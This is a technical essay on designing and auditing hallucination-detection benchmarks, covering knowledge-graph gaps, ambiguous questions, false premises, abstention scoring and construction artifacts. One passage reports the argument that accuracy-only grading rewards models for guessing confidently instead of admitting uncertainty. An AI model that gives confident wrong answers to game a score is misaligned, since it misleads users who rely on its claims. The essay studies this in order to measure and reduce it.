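The votes removed about 3.6% of the test items but only 1.1% of the training items. Either the test items were worse or the annotators checked them more strictly. If the groups shared the work equally, each annotator read about 8,450 items, which is a heavy workload.

Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.858 for the annotators. Fleiss's kappa extends Cohen's to more than two labellers, and 0.858 is high. But they calculated it after removing the 258 test items, and leaving out disputed items raises kappa. Suppose two people label 100 items, half of them false, and disagree on 10. Their kappa is 0.80. Removing five of the disputed items raises it to 0.89, although neither person's labels have changed. The published figure describes agreement on the finished test set and probably overstates how easy the original items were to judge.

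### Questions with more than one right answer

One of FactCHD's examples shows how a walk can produce a bad question. The question, from the prompt for writing chains of evidence, is how many children the head of government had in the country where the distributor of the film *The Killer Inside Me* is located. The walk goes from the film to Warner Bros., then to Warner Bros. Animation, the United States, John F. Kennedy and the number four. The answer given is that Kennedy had two children, and its label is non-factual.

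The United States has had dozens of heads of government, and the question doesn't specify Kennedy. Wikidata stores dates of office as qualifiers, but the facts in the prompt don't include them. The number of children is also debatable, because only two of Kennedy's four children survived infancy.

In a second example, from the prompt for testing detectors, the question is about the language code of the variety of English in *Land of the Lost*. The answer is "en-GB", the code for British English, and the label is again non-factual. The explanation gives the right code as "en-AU", for Australian English, apparently because the graph lists Australian English as a part of English. *Land of the Lost* is American, so the label is right but the explanation is wrong, and a detector that gave the correct reason would lose marks on its explanation.

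Builders can avoid some of these errors by not using ChatGPT. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses fixed grammatical rules to turn walks of one to four hops into questions, and which produced about 10 million examples for each number of hops. The rules can't invent facts, but they don't guarantee that a question has only one answer. For example, they produce the phrase "the country of citizenship of Marie Curie", but Curie held Polish, Russian and French citizenship, as Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) note in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, a survey of gaps in knowledge graphs.

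More recent methods check directly that each question has only one answer. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) requires exactly one answer in a dated copy of Wikidata, and tests this with a query in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs. *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) builds each question from a named entity, replacing names with descriptions one step at a time. After each step, a program checks that the answer is still unique and that the new condition is necessary.

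The second check matters because an unnecessary condition can make an item look harder than it is. For example, a detector can ignore the birthplace in the question "Which person born in Warsaw won Nobel Prizes in both Physics and Chemistry?" because only Curie won both. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) introduces GTSQA, a set of graph-based questions. About 26% of its training questions use more facts than they need.

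Two audits give some idea of how common bad items are. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked over 1,000 items from 16 knowledge-graph question sets and found that the stored answer was correct for only 57% on average. Some answers were out of date, such as one naming Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, and others were incomplete. For most sets the sample was only 60 items, so the figures for individual sets are rough, but the problem was clearly widespread.

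The audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) covered 557 Wikidata questions about little-known subjects and led to 119 changes. Of these, 51 replaced the whole question, only four corrected a fact, and 64 made the question more specific. "In what year was Putnam founded?", for example, doesn't identify which Putnam. Unclear questions were thus a more common problem than wrong facts, at least among the items that the auditors repaired rather than replaced.

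Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also built their own set. A language model wrote each question, its answers and a SPARQL query, and a program accepted the item if the query returned the same answers. In a manual check of 300 items, 96% were accurate, a large improvement on 57%. I expect most of FactCHD's graph-based items would benefit from the same check, but the query can't find an answer that the graph lacks.

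### Missing facts

Suppose each true fact is missing from a graph with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ facts behind an item are present is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ present}) = (1-p)^n$$

If each fact independently has a probability $p = 0.05$ of being wrong, a two-hop chain is free of errors $0.95^2 \approx 90\%$ of the time, and a ten-member set only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time.

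The 60% is more worrying than it looks beside the 90%, because missing facts affect set-operation items differently from multi-hop and comparison items. If the fact that Warsaw is in Poland is missing, a walk from Curie stops at Warsaw and produces no multi-hop item. A missing birth year likewise prevents a comparison. These gaps reduce the number of items but don't affect the labels of the rest. If a member of a set is missing, however, the query still returns an answer, with no sign that it is incomplete.

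Razniewski and colleagues use an example graph in which Curie has a Nobel Prize in Physics but not the one in Chemistry. Removing the same prize from the small graph above has these effects:

| Operation | Complete graph | Without Curie's Chemistry prize |
|---|---|---|
| Both won | Chemistry | None |
| At least one won | Physics, Chemistry, Peace | Physics, Chemistry, Peace |
| Pauling won but not Curie | Peace | Chemistry, Peace |

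Suppose a knowledge graph lists Linus Pauling's Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and Peace but omits Marie Curie's prize in Chemistry. Asked in which field both scientists won, a model correctly answers "Chemistry", but a benchmark builder who trusts the graph labels this a hallucination because the graph shows no shared field. Asked in which fields Pauling won but Curie didn't, a model that answers "Chemistry and Peace" is wrong, but the builder labels it correct. The omission doesn't change the list of fields in which at least one of them won, because the graph still contains Pauling's Chemistry prize.

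By the same calculation, unions are much more robust to missing facts than intersections. With 5% of facts missing, the graph lacks at least one of the two Chemistry prizes about 10% of the time, which leaves the intersection empty. Chemistry disappears from the union only when both prizes are missing, which happens 0.25% of the time.

These wrong labels can also affect the ranking of detectors. A claim checker that searches the web would find Curie's second prize and call "Chemistry" correct, and the benchmark would count this as a mistake. A detector trained on items built from the same incomplete graph might call the answer false and be scored as correct, which would raise its score relative to the claim checker's even though the claim checker was right.

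FactCHD items can omit facts that are in Wikidata, because the prompt gives ChatGPT only part of the graph. In the set-operation example, the prompt contains facts about *Mission: Impossible II* and *The Last Samurai*. The question is which English-language films Tom Cruise produced and Hans Zimmer composed for, and the response given as correct lists these two. That response was already incomplete when Chen and colleagues published the prompt, because Cruise was also a producer of *Top Gun: Maverick* (2022) and Zimmer was one of its composers.

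The 5% figure is far too low for some relations. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) cites a finding by Google that 71% of the people in Freebase, a large knowledge graph of the time, had no recorded birthplace, and 75% had no recorded nationality. Those figures are old, and they cover many obscure people, so a benchmark about famous scientists would have fewer gaps.

The assumption of independence is also wrong, but in the other direction, because gaps tend to cluster around little-known subjects. Suppose half of all ten-member sets have no missing facts, and each fact has a 10% chance of being missing from the other half. On average, 5% of facts are still missing, but the share of complete sets rises from 60% to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 67\%$. The remaining errors are mostly in the obscure sets, where annotators are least likely to notice them.

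A builder also needs a rule for facts that the graph doesn't contain. The closed-world assumption treats them as false, while the open-world assumption treats them as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens. Under the closed-world assumption, the query wrongly includes any American winner whose citizenship is missing from the graph. Under the open-world assumption, it returns nobody, because any winner might have a US citizenship that the graph lacks. Neither assumption works for difference items unless the builder knows that the set being subtracted is complete.

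It is practical to use sets with a known size or a clear boundary. Razniewski and colleagues suggest comparing the number of members in the graph with a count from a text, such as the number of Nobel laureates in physics. They also give United Nations member countries as a set that a graph can cover completely. "Hobbies of Albert Einstein" is a bad choice because nobody can say when the list is complete.

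Even careful people make mistakes about what belongs to a set. In a footnote, the same survey describes Curie as one of only two people who have received two Nobel Prizes. Only two people have won in two different fields, but John Bardeen, Frederick Sanger and Barry Sharpless each won twice in the same field.

### Deriving new facts with rules

*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li et al., 2025) uses logical rules to derive facts that its database doesn't state. Its system, Drowzee, extends the version in *Drowzee* (2024). Both use logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer uses them to answer queries. For example, if the facts are that elephants are bigger than dogs and dogs are bigger than cats, and a rule says that "bigger than" is transitive, the program can conclude that elephants are bigger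 than cats.

The system has four rules for facts that don't involve time. The examples here are about Curie and Pauling:

- Inverse: Curie advised the chemist Marguerite Perey, so Perey was advised by Curie.
- Symmetric: Linus Pauling was married to Ava Helen Pauling, so Ava Helen was married to Linus.
- Transitive: Portland is in Oregon and Oregon is in the United States, so Portland is in the United States.
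- Negation: the database has no record of Curie being an Australian citizen, so she was not one.

Temporal operators add statements whose truth depends on time, such as Li and colleagues' examples about Charles Dickens and the Victorian era. On the small graph, a temporal question could be whether Pauling was born before Curie won her first Nobel Prize. He was, since he was born in 1901 and she won in 1903. Some temporal items therefore resemble FactCHD's comparison items, with dates as the values being compared.

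Generating and running a test takes five steps:

1. Extract facts from large knowledge databases and store them in a form that a logic program can read.
2. Apply the rules to derive new facts.
3. Turn the derived facts into questions with known answers, and put them into prompts.
4. Collect the answers of the language models under test.
5. Convert each answer into a simplified structure of its meaning, and compare it with the known answer. If the two are not similar enough, count a hallucination.

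Li and colleagues ran 7,200 non-temporal and 1,800 temporal test cases on nine models that are now old. Hallucination rates ranged across models from 24.7% to 59.8% on the non-temporal cases and from 16.7% to 39.2% on the temporal ones. The two groups contain different questions, so the lower temporal rates don't show that reasoning about time is easier for models.

Drowzee's false answers are natural hallucinations, unlike those in FactCHD's graph-based items. The drawback is that a program labels each answer only at the last step, by comparing it with the known answer. A builder using these answers to test other detectors would need people to check at least a sample of the labels.

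The rules also differ in how they handle missing facts. The inverse, symmetric and transitive rules only build on facts that the database contains, so a gap means fewer test cases. The negation rule makes the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the database as false. In the example graph that Razniewski and colleagues use, Curie's only citizenship is Polish, so the rule would generate the false statement that she was never a French citizen. A model that correctly said she was one would then count as hallucinating. But if the rule were dropped and every yes-or-no question asked whether a derived fact was true, a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score.

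## Checking what the chosen types leave out

A builder can check a list of types against both real answers and existing benchmark items. The school with the history chatbot could try to assign a type to each of its 300 real answers, and any answer that fit none would show a gap in the list. It could also tag items from an existing benchmark with any operations the list doesn't name, because an operation can occur in the items without having its own category.

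Tagging a modest sample is enough. If none of 300 random FactCHD items involves counting, the whole test set probably contains fewer than 70 that do, and a detector could get all of them wrong and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy.

### Operations without a category of their own

Besides FactCHD's four patterns, at least six operations are common in ordinary questions. Each example in this table is false.

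| Operation | False statement | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Marie Curie never won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | Her 1911 prize |
| Counting | Linus Pauling won three Nobel Prizes. | A complete list of his prizes, which has two |
| Superlative | Monte Perdido is the highest mountain in the Pyrenees. | One higher mountain, such as Aneto |
| Quantifier | All of Pauling's Nobel Prizes were for science. | One exception, his Peace Prize |
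| Change over time | Adam Silver was the NBA's commissioner in 2010. | The dates of office: David Stern held the post until 2014 |
| Nested operations | The person who won Nobel Prizes in both Physics and Chemistry was born in Paris. | An intersection (Curie), then her birthplace (Warsaw) |

Some of these probably occur in FactCHD under another name. Many of its single-fact items come from FEVER, whose annotators negated some claims. The question about Kennedy's children is about a number, although the graph stores that number as one fact. But Chen and colleagues break their scores down only by the four patterns, so a detector that failed on every negated claim would just have a slightly lower single-fact score.

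Most of the false statements in the table are easy to refute, while true statements of the same kinds can be much harder to confirm. One Peace Prize disproves the claim about Pauling. To confirm that all of Curie's Nobel Prizes were for science, a detector has to know that it has seen every prize she won. In symbols, a statement of the form

$$\forall x\,\big(P(x) \to Q(x)\big)$$

is false as soon as one $x$ has property $P$ but not $Q$, and true only if there is no such $x$ anywhere. True superlatives and many true negations have the same problem. A claim checker may find no page that directly confirms "Curie never won the Peace Prize" and raise a false alarm, so a benchmark needs true examples of these operations as well as false ones.

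Operations can be nested, so a category for every combination could make the list endless. Giving each item several tags is more practical. The last example in the table would get "intersection" and "single fact", and a negated multi-hop claim would keep both of its labels, whereas FactKG labels it only "negation". Benchmark builders can also generate many of the missing items. Drowzee's rules, for instance, already produce statements about time.

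### Questions with false premises

Any list of operations covers only questions that have an answer. "Which year did Albert Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" has the form of a single-fact question, but it has no answer because Einstein's only Nobel Prize was in Physics. In a knowledge graph, the query returns nothing. Chen and colleagues started from walks along facts in the graph, so their method has no step that would deliberately produce such a question.

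*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) is a set of 700 multi-hop questions with false premises, ten for each combination of seven countries and ten subjects. One question is which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's 125 kg freestyle at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried Iran's flag. Nemati carried the flag in Rio in 2016, but no Iranian won that event there. Iran's only gold in men's freestyle went to Hassan Yazdani in the 74 kg class.

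A language model drafted the questions from facts in Wikipedia pages. One reviewer then chose and often rewrote them, and another checked that each contained a falsehood. Every question has four options: three plausible names, places or numbers, and "I do not know", the only one counted as correct. If a model chose it, the researchers asked the model to choose between two reasons, a lack of knowledge or false information in the question. In a separate test, four of the models wrote an answer with an explanation instead of choosing an option.

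| Model (tested in February 2025) | Chose "I do not know" | Gave the false premise as the reason | Correct in the written format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 46% | 23% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 1% | not tested |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5% | 6% | not tested |

Picking at random among four options would give 25%, so four of the six models did worse than chance, evidently because they tended to choose the plausible options. The middle column is probably a share of the "I do not know" replies rather than of all questions, since GPT-4o's figure is higher there than in the previous column. If so, even Claude recognised the false premise in only about $0.46 \times 0.23 \approx 11\%$ of the questions.

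These models are now old, but the change in their ranking between formats is still a useful warning. Gemini ranked second of the four in the multiple-choice format and last in the written one, on questions with the same false premises. The type of multi-hop question made less difference, with accuracy across the six models averaging 27% on comparisons and 21% on intersections.

The scoring also penalizes some reasonable answers. One question is about an assassinated US president who saw a lot of combat as a volunteer in the Black Hawk War. Abraham Lincoln volunteered in that war but never saw combat. Shafiei and colleagues count only "I do not know" as correct, so a model that answers "Lincoln" is marked wrong even though the question is plainly about him. The best reply would name Lincoln and correct the detail about combat, but none of the four options does both.

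In a detector benchmark, each question with a false premise should have at least two answers, one that accepts the premise ("Hassan Yazdani") and one that rejects it ("No Iranian won that event"). If every answer accepted the premise, a detector could score well by flagging every question of this type without reading the answer.

### Answers that should have been "I don't know"

Suppose a model's best guess at the name of Afonso II's mother has a 20% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. A model therefore gets its highest average score by guessing every time, however unsure it is. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, take this argument from Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that hallucination persists because this kind of grading rewards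 overconfidence during training.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the guess is right with probability $q$, guessing pays only when

$$q - k(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer if it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of $k = 1$, it should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with $k = 3$, only if it is at least 75% sure.

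Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares language models. Their benchmark, AA-Omniscience, originally had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than a wrong answer. A separate model sorts the replies into four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies in these classes, the two main measures are

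$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score sets the penalty at $k = 1$. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right, so it measures how often a model that lacks the answer gives a wrong one anyway. People easily misread it as the share of a model's answers that are false.

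Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% at medium effort, so changing the effort setting alone can change the rate considerably.

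The same page lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% of all questions wrong. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate must be about 12/21, or 57%, give or take a few points for rounding. That is one of the higher rates among these leading models, even though the model answers only about one question in eight incorrectly. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that probably declines most questions.

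Bang and colleagues use the same name for a different fraction, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model attempted. Two invented models, each asked 100 questions and giving no partial answers, show how much the difference matters.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong out of all not right (AA-Omniscience) | Wrong out of all attempted (HalluLens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
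| Knowledgeable model | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12/20 = 60% | 12/92 = 13% |
| Cautious model | 20 | 8 | 72 | 8/80 = 10% | 8/28 = 29% |

With both models' answers unchanged, the cautious model hallucinates less by the first definition and more by the second. The HalluLens rate matters more to a user who ignores refusals, while the AA-Omniscience rate is more useful for judging whether a model can identify when to stop and search.

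Either rate should be reported with a measure of the model's knowledge. A model that declined every question would have an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate of 0%, and Jackson and colleagues note that its net score of zero would have put it fourth among the 36 models in their original test. Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding hallucination in its overall index of model ability, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

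Comparisons over time are also risky, because the questions can change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October the firm switched to a set of 3,000 questions that left out those that had become too easy, and in November it reported 59% for Astra's successor. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the newer model guesses more.

AA-Omniscience tests models rather than detectors, but its four classes would also solve a problem in detector benchmarks. FactCHD has only the labels "factual" and "non-factual", and neither fits "I don't know", which makes no claim about the subject. With a separate label for replies that attempt no answer, a builder could report how often a detector wrongly flags them and keep them out of the precision and recall for other replies.

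### Long answers that mix true and false claims

A label for the whole answer works well if the answer is one sentence about Afonso's mother. The chance of at least one error grows quickly as answers get longer. With 20 independent claims that are each 98% likely to be correct, about a third of answers contain a mistake. If each claim is only 71% likely to be correct, practically all answers do.

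That lower figure is realistic for a 2024 model. In one part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues had models write long answers about subjects from Wikipedia, such as the effects of a cyclone on the island of Réunion, and measured precision, the share of claims that had support. GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 13 models, at 71%. Llama 3.1 405B, which had done best at declining to describe things that don't exist, scored 57%.

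Real errors are not independent, so somewhat fewer answers would contain a mistake, but whole-answer labels would still be nearly useless because a program that flagged every answer would get an F1 close to 1. Labeling each claim separately avoids this. It also allows each error to have its own pattern type, which is needed when a biography of Curie gives both a wrong birthplace and a wrong count of her prizes, since no single pattern describes both.

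### True statements that the supplied text doesn't support

FactCHD's items come without a source text, so they can't test whether a detector notices additions that are true but unsupported by the source. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built FHSumBench to see whether LLM judges can tell true additions from false ones.

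The benchmark starts with correct summaries of news articles and, in some of them, adds a short description from Wikidata to a name. In a summary of an article about a murder charge, "Belfast" became "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom" in one version and "Belfast, a city in America" in another. The article doesn't say which country Belfast is in, so both versions are unfaithful to it, but only the second is false. The benchmark has 1,336 summaries, split roughly equally between true additions, false additions and no addition.

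GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.46 over these three classes when it judged from the article and its own knowledge, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The true additions were the main difficulty. Qi and colleagues examined 30 mistakes that GPT-4o made when prompted to reason step by step. In 19, it reported no hallucination because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the addition came from the article. In another nine, it called the addition false for lack of evidence, and in the last two it reasoned incorrectly.

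A judge's knowledge helps it check factual correctness but can hinder it when checking faithfulness. A method that first searched the article for evidence and then searched elsewhere for any missing background corrected 11 of the 19 cases.

The ranking also changed with the dataset. With that two-stage method, GPT-4o beat Llama 3 8B on FHSumBench, with an F1 of 0.50 to 0.46, but the smaller Llama model won by 0.48 to 0.45 on an older set called M-XSum. False additions make up 92% of the samples in M-XSum. This different mix of errors may explain the reversal, but so may the source of the errors. Older summarisers made the errors in M-XSum, whereas Qi and colleagues inserted the errors in FHSumBench. The inserted errors all have the same grammatical form, a description after a name, and the researchers concede that someone could train a detector to exploit this.

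Benchmark builders can leave out true additions if they care only about factual correctness. If they need both properties, they should store two labels for every statement, because a single label such as "hallucinated" can't distinguish the two descriptions of Belfast.

### Comparing the mix with real answers

A test set can include the right types of error in the wrong proportions. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) compared claims that models had written for RAGTruth with those in D2C, a synthetic set for training a small detector that checks claims against documents. For each claim, GPT-4o listed the linked facts in the source document and picked out those the claim depended on. The claim's hop count is the number of these facts in the largest connected group.

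| Facts to connect | RAGTruth: text from data | RAGTruth: summaries | RAGTruth: answers to questions | Synthetic set (D2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| Two | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| Three | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Four or more | 7.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

Claims with four or more connected facts were about five to seven times as common in the models' writing as in the synthetic set. A benchmark that copied the synthetic mix would test detectors on claims that are too simple, at least for systems that write from documents.

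"Hop" has a broader meaning here than in FactCHD, so FactCHD's 64% of single-fact items isn't directly comparable with these figures. The sentence "Curie was born in Warsaw and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" has two connected facts and would count as two hops here, although a detector can check each fact separately. FactCHD's multi-hop items require a detector to follow a chain of facts.

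More importantly, Lei and colleagues counted hops only in positive samples, the claims that the source supports, because the facts in an unsupported claim may not appear in the source. The table therefore shows the distribution of hops among supported claims, which can be very different from the distribution among errors. For example, if a model writes 500 one-hop claims and 500 longer ones, and gets 5% of the one-hop claims and 15% of the longer ones wrong, one-hop claims make up about 53% of the supported claims but 25% of the errors.

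| | One-hop | Longer | One-hop share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Correct claims | 475 | 425 | 53% |
| False claims | 25 | 75 | 25% |

The correct claims alone would suggest that one-hop items should make up about half of the benchmark, but only a quarter of the real errors are one-hop. The counts from RAGTruth are good evidence that the synthetic claims were too simple. A builder still has to collect false answers and sort them to set the proportions of the false items.

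### The type of item and the cause of the mistake

Even a perfect count of errors by pattern wouldn't explain why models make them. A pattern type describes the facts needed to check an item, and models can get the same item wrong for different reasons. Suppose two models both answer "France" when asked which country Marie Curie's birthplace is in today. Both answers count as multi-hop errors. To find the cause of each, a researcher can ask the model about each hop in a new conversation, so that earlier replies don't help.

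| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is Curie's birthplace in today? | France | France |
| Where was Curie born? | Paris | Warsaw |
| Which country is Warsaw in? | Poland | Poland |
| Which country is Paris in? | France | France |

Model A has one wrong fact, that Curie was born in Paris, and its answer, "France", follows logically from it. Model B has all the facts it needs but fails to combine them, perhaps because Curie is strongly associated with France, where she spent her career. Correcting the birthplace would fix A, but B already has the right birthplace and would need to work through the steps before answering.

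The question about the Iranian wrestler can be split in the same way. A model that answers "Hassan Yazdani" may have learned incorrectly that he won the 125 kg class, or it may have learned that he won at 74 kg but failed to use that fact when answering. A researcher could find out which by asking the model for his weight class in 2016.

A correct answer can come from a wrong fact too. A third model might have wrongly learned that Curie was born in Kraków, which is also in Poland, and answer "Poland". The benchmark would rightly label this answer factual, but asking for her city of birth would reveal the error.

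Across a whole benchmark, a researcher can measure how often a model fails to join facts by counting only the questions where it knows every hop. If a model gets both hops right on 80 of 100 questions but answers the combined question wrongly on 20 of those 80, its failure rate is 25%. The researcher should ask each question several times, because a model's replies vary and a single reply can point to the wrong cause.

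The cause of an error also matters when choosing a detector. In FactCHD's item about Chris Paul and Franklin Roosevelt, only the comparison of their heights is wrong, so a claim checker that looks up the two heights will find no error unless it also treats the conclusion as a claim. If a height had been wrong and the comparison valid, looking up the heights would have been enough.

FactCHD can't show how often each cause of hallucination occurs in practice, because ChatGPT was prompted to write its false multi-hop, comparison and set-operation answers. ChatGPT may have known every fact and combined them correctly before writing a false answer as instructed, so asking it about each hop separately wouldn't show why the answer is false.

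## Obtaining false answers and checking for clues that give them away

A benchmark builder can collect false answers that models gave by mistake, create conditions that make mistakes more likely, or have false answers written deliberately. Each method can leave construction artifacts, which are clues that let a detector tell true answers from false ones without checking the facts. For example, if the true answers come from an encyclopedia and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, a detector could score well by recognising ChatGPT's style.

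### Errors that models make by themselves

Natural hallucinations are the closest to the errors a detector has to find in use, but collecting them can take a lot of work. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark about reviews of scientific papers, two experts compared 1,161 real reviews with the papers and found 20 hallucinations, a rate of about 1.7%. At that rate, collecting 1,000 hallucinations would require about 58,000 reviews.

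Other material has far more errors, but the builder has little control over how many. RAGTruth's answers are all natural, and their hallucination rates range from 4% for GPT-4 answering questions to 95% for Llama 2 13B describing businesses (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*).

Natural errors can also be hard to classify. *OptArgus* (2026), which covers errors in the mathematical models that language models write for planning problems, notes that one natural output can contain several interacting errors. When someone inserts an error into a correct output, it is the only error, and its type is known from the start.

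### Making errors likelier

Belikova and Rykov give two examples of this intermediate approach. PsiloQA withholds a text that the model needs to answer, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that are likely to cause errors. People or programs still have to label the answers, but they spend less time on correct ones. However, the resulting set contains too many of the errors that these conditions cause.

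Part of *HaluEval* consists of ChatGPT's own answers to general queries, although Belikova and Rykov class the whole benchmark as synthetic. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) started with 52,000 queries, had ChatGPT answer each one three times, and kept the 5,000 queries whose answers were least alike. Three people labelled each answer and marked 977 of the 5,000 (19.5%) as hallucinated. The rate on ordinary queries was probably lower, since these 5,000 were chosen for the disagreement between ChatGPT's answers.

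This selection also affects the comparison of detectors. If ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer three times, the query was probably excluded, so the set lacks many of the errors that sampling methods miss. But the correct answers in the set also come from queries with inconsistent replies, which should cause sampling methods to raise more false alarms. It is hard to predict which effect is larger, so this part of HaluEval is poorly suited to comparing sampling methods with claim checkers.

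### Writing errors to order

The other 30,000 false answers in HaluEval are prompted hallucinations, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. For question answering, Li and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Take a question, its right answer and a relevant passage from HotpotQA, an existing set of multi-hop questions.
2. Give all three to ChatGPT and ask for a plausible but false answer. The prompt lists four ways to go wrong, much like those in FactCHD's prompts.
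3. Get a second false answer by teaching ChatGPT the same instructions in stages, over a conversation.
4. Show ChatGPT both false answers and tell it to pick the correct one. Neither is correct, so it should pick the more plausible.

In the prompt's own example, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70".

This method is cheap, gives every question a matching pair of answers, and lets the builder decide how many errors of each type to make. But it covers only the types the builder thought of. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a study of errors in code completion, uses prompts for four types and lists real mistakes that these leave out, such as off-by-one errors (for instance, a loop that runs one time too many).

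The labels depend on the instructions too. When tested as a detector, ChatGPT missed 3,868 of HaluEval's summarisation items, including 3,106 of a type that Li and colleagues describe as factually correct but in conflict with the context. A detector of factual correctness should pass such statements, but HaluEval would count this as an error.

Step 4 probably made the questions harder for ChatGPT than for other detectors, because it kept the false answers that ChatGPT judged plausible. ChatGPT was right on 62.6% of the question-answering items, compared with 69.8% for Anthropic's Claude 2. But on dialogue, where Li and colleagues used the same kind of filter, ChatGPT scored 72.4% and Claude 2 scored 64.7%, so the filter alone didn't determine the ranking.

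Two features of the procedure could leave clues in the answers. The right answers come from HotpotQA while ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so a detector could label answers by recognizing ChatGPT's writing. The prompt also allows a false answer to have "about 5 more words" than the right one, which is a lot when the right answer has three words. FactCHD avoids the first problem in its multi-hop, comparison and set-operation items, because ChatGPT wrote both the true and false answers.

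| Source of false answers | Cost | Control | Coverage | Likely clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | High, especially if errors are rare | Low | Whatever the chosen models get wrong | Tasks or topics with unusually many errors |
| Made likelier | Medium | Medium | Too many errors of the kind the conditions cause | Signs of the conditions, such as a missing text |
| Prompted or inserted | Low | High | Only the types the builder listed | Length, style and wording |

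A benchmark builder can combine these sources, for instance by using prompted errors to get enough set-operation items, then checking whether the results also hold for natural errors.

### A baseline that only compares words

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that clues explain much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets. Most use a model's activations, and the rest use token probabilities, repeated sampling or the model's own assessment of its answer. All 22 ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and a few also ran on eleven other open models.

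In four of the datasets, the model's input reportedly contains both the correct answer and the false one. These are HaluEval, the medical set MedHallu, a set of legal questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model answered freely. People then labeled the answers in RAGTruth, and an automated judge labeled those in HaluBench.

As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a baseline that has no access to the model and only compares words:

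$$s(r) = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of numbers, one per word, with high values for words that are frequent in the text but rare in the whole collection. The cosine between two texts' lists is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. If all words had equal weight, "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" would have a cosine of 2/3, because they share two of their three words.

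As written, the formula gives one value for each pair of answers, but computing AUROC requires a score for every answer. Presumably the answer being tested replaces $r_{\text{hal}}$. A right answer copied from the reference then scores 1, and a false answer with different words scores less.

This table shows the AUROC of the baseline and four detectors on four of the datasets. DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, which uses the changes in activations between a model's layers. SAPLMA is a simpler probe from 2023 that uses one layer.

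| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap baseline | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | No value |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
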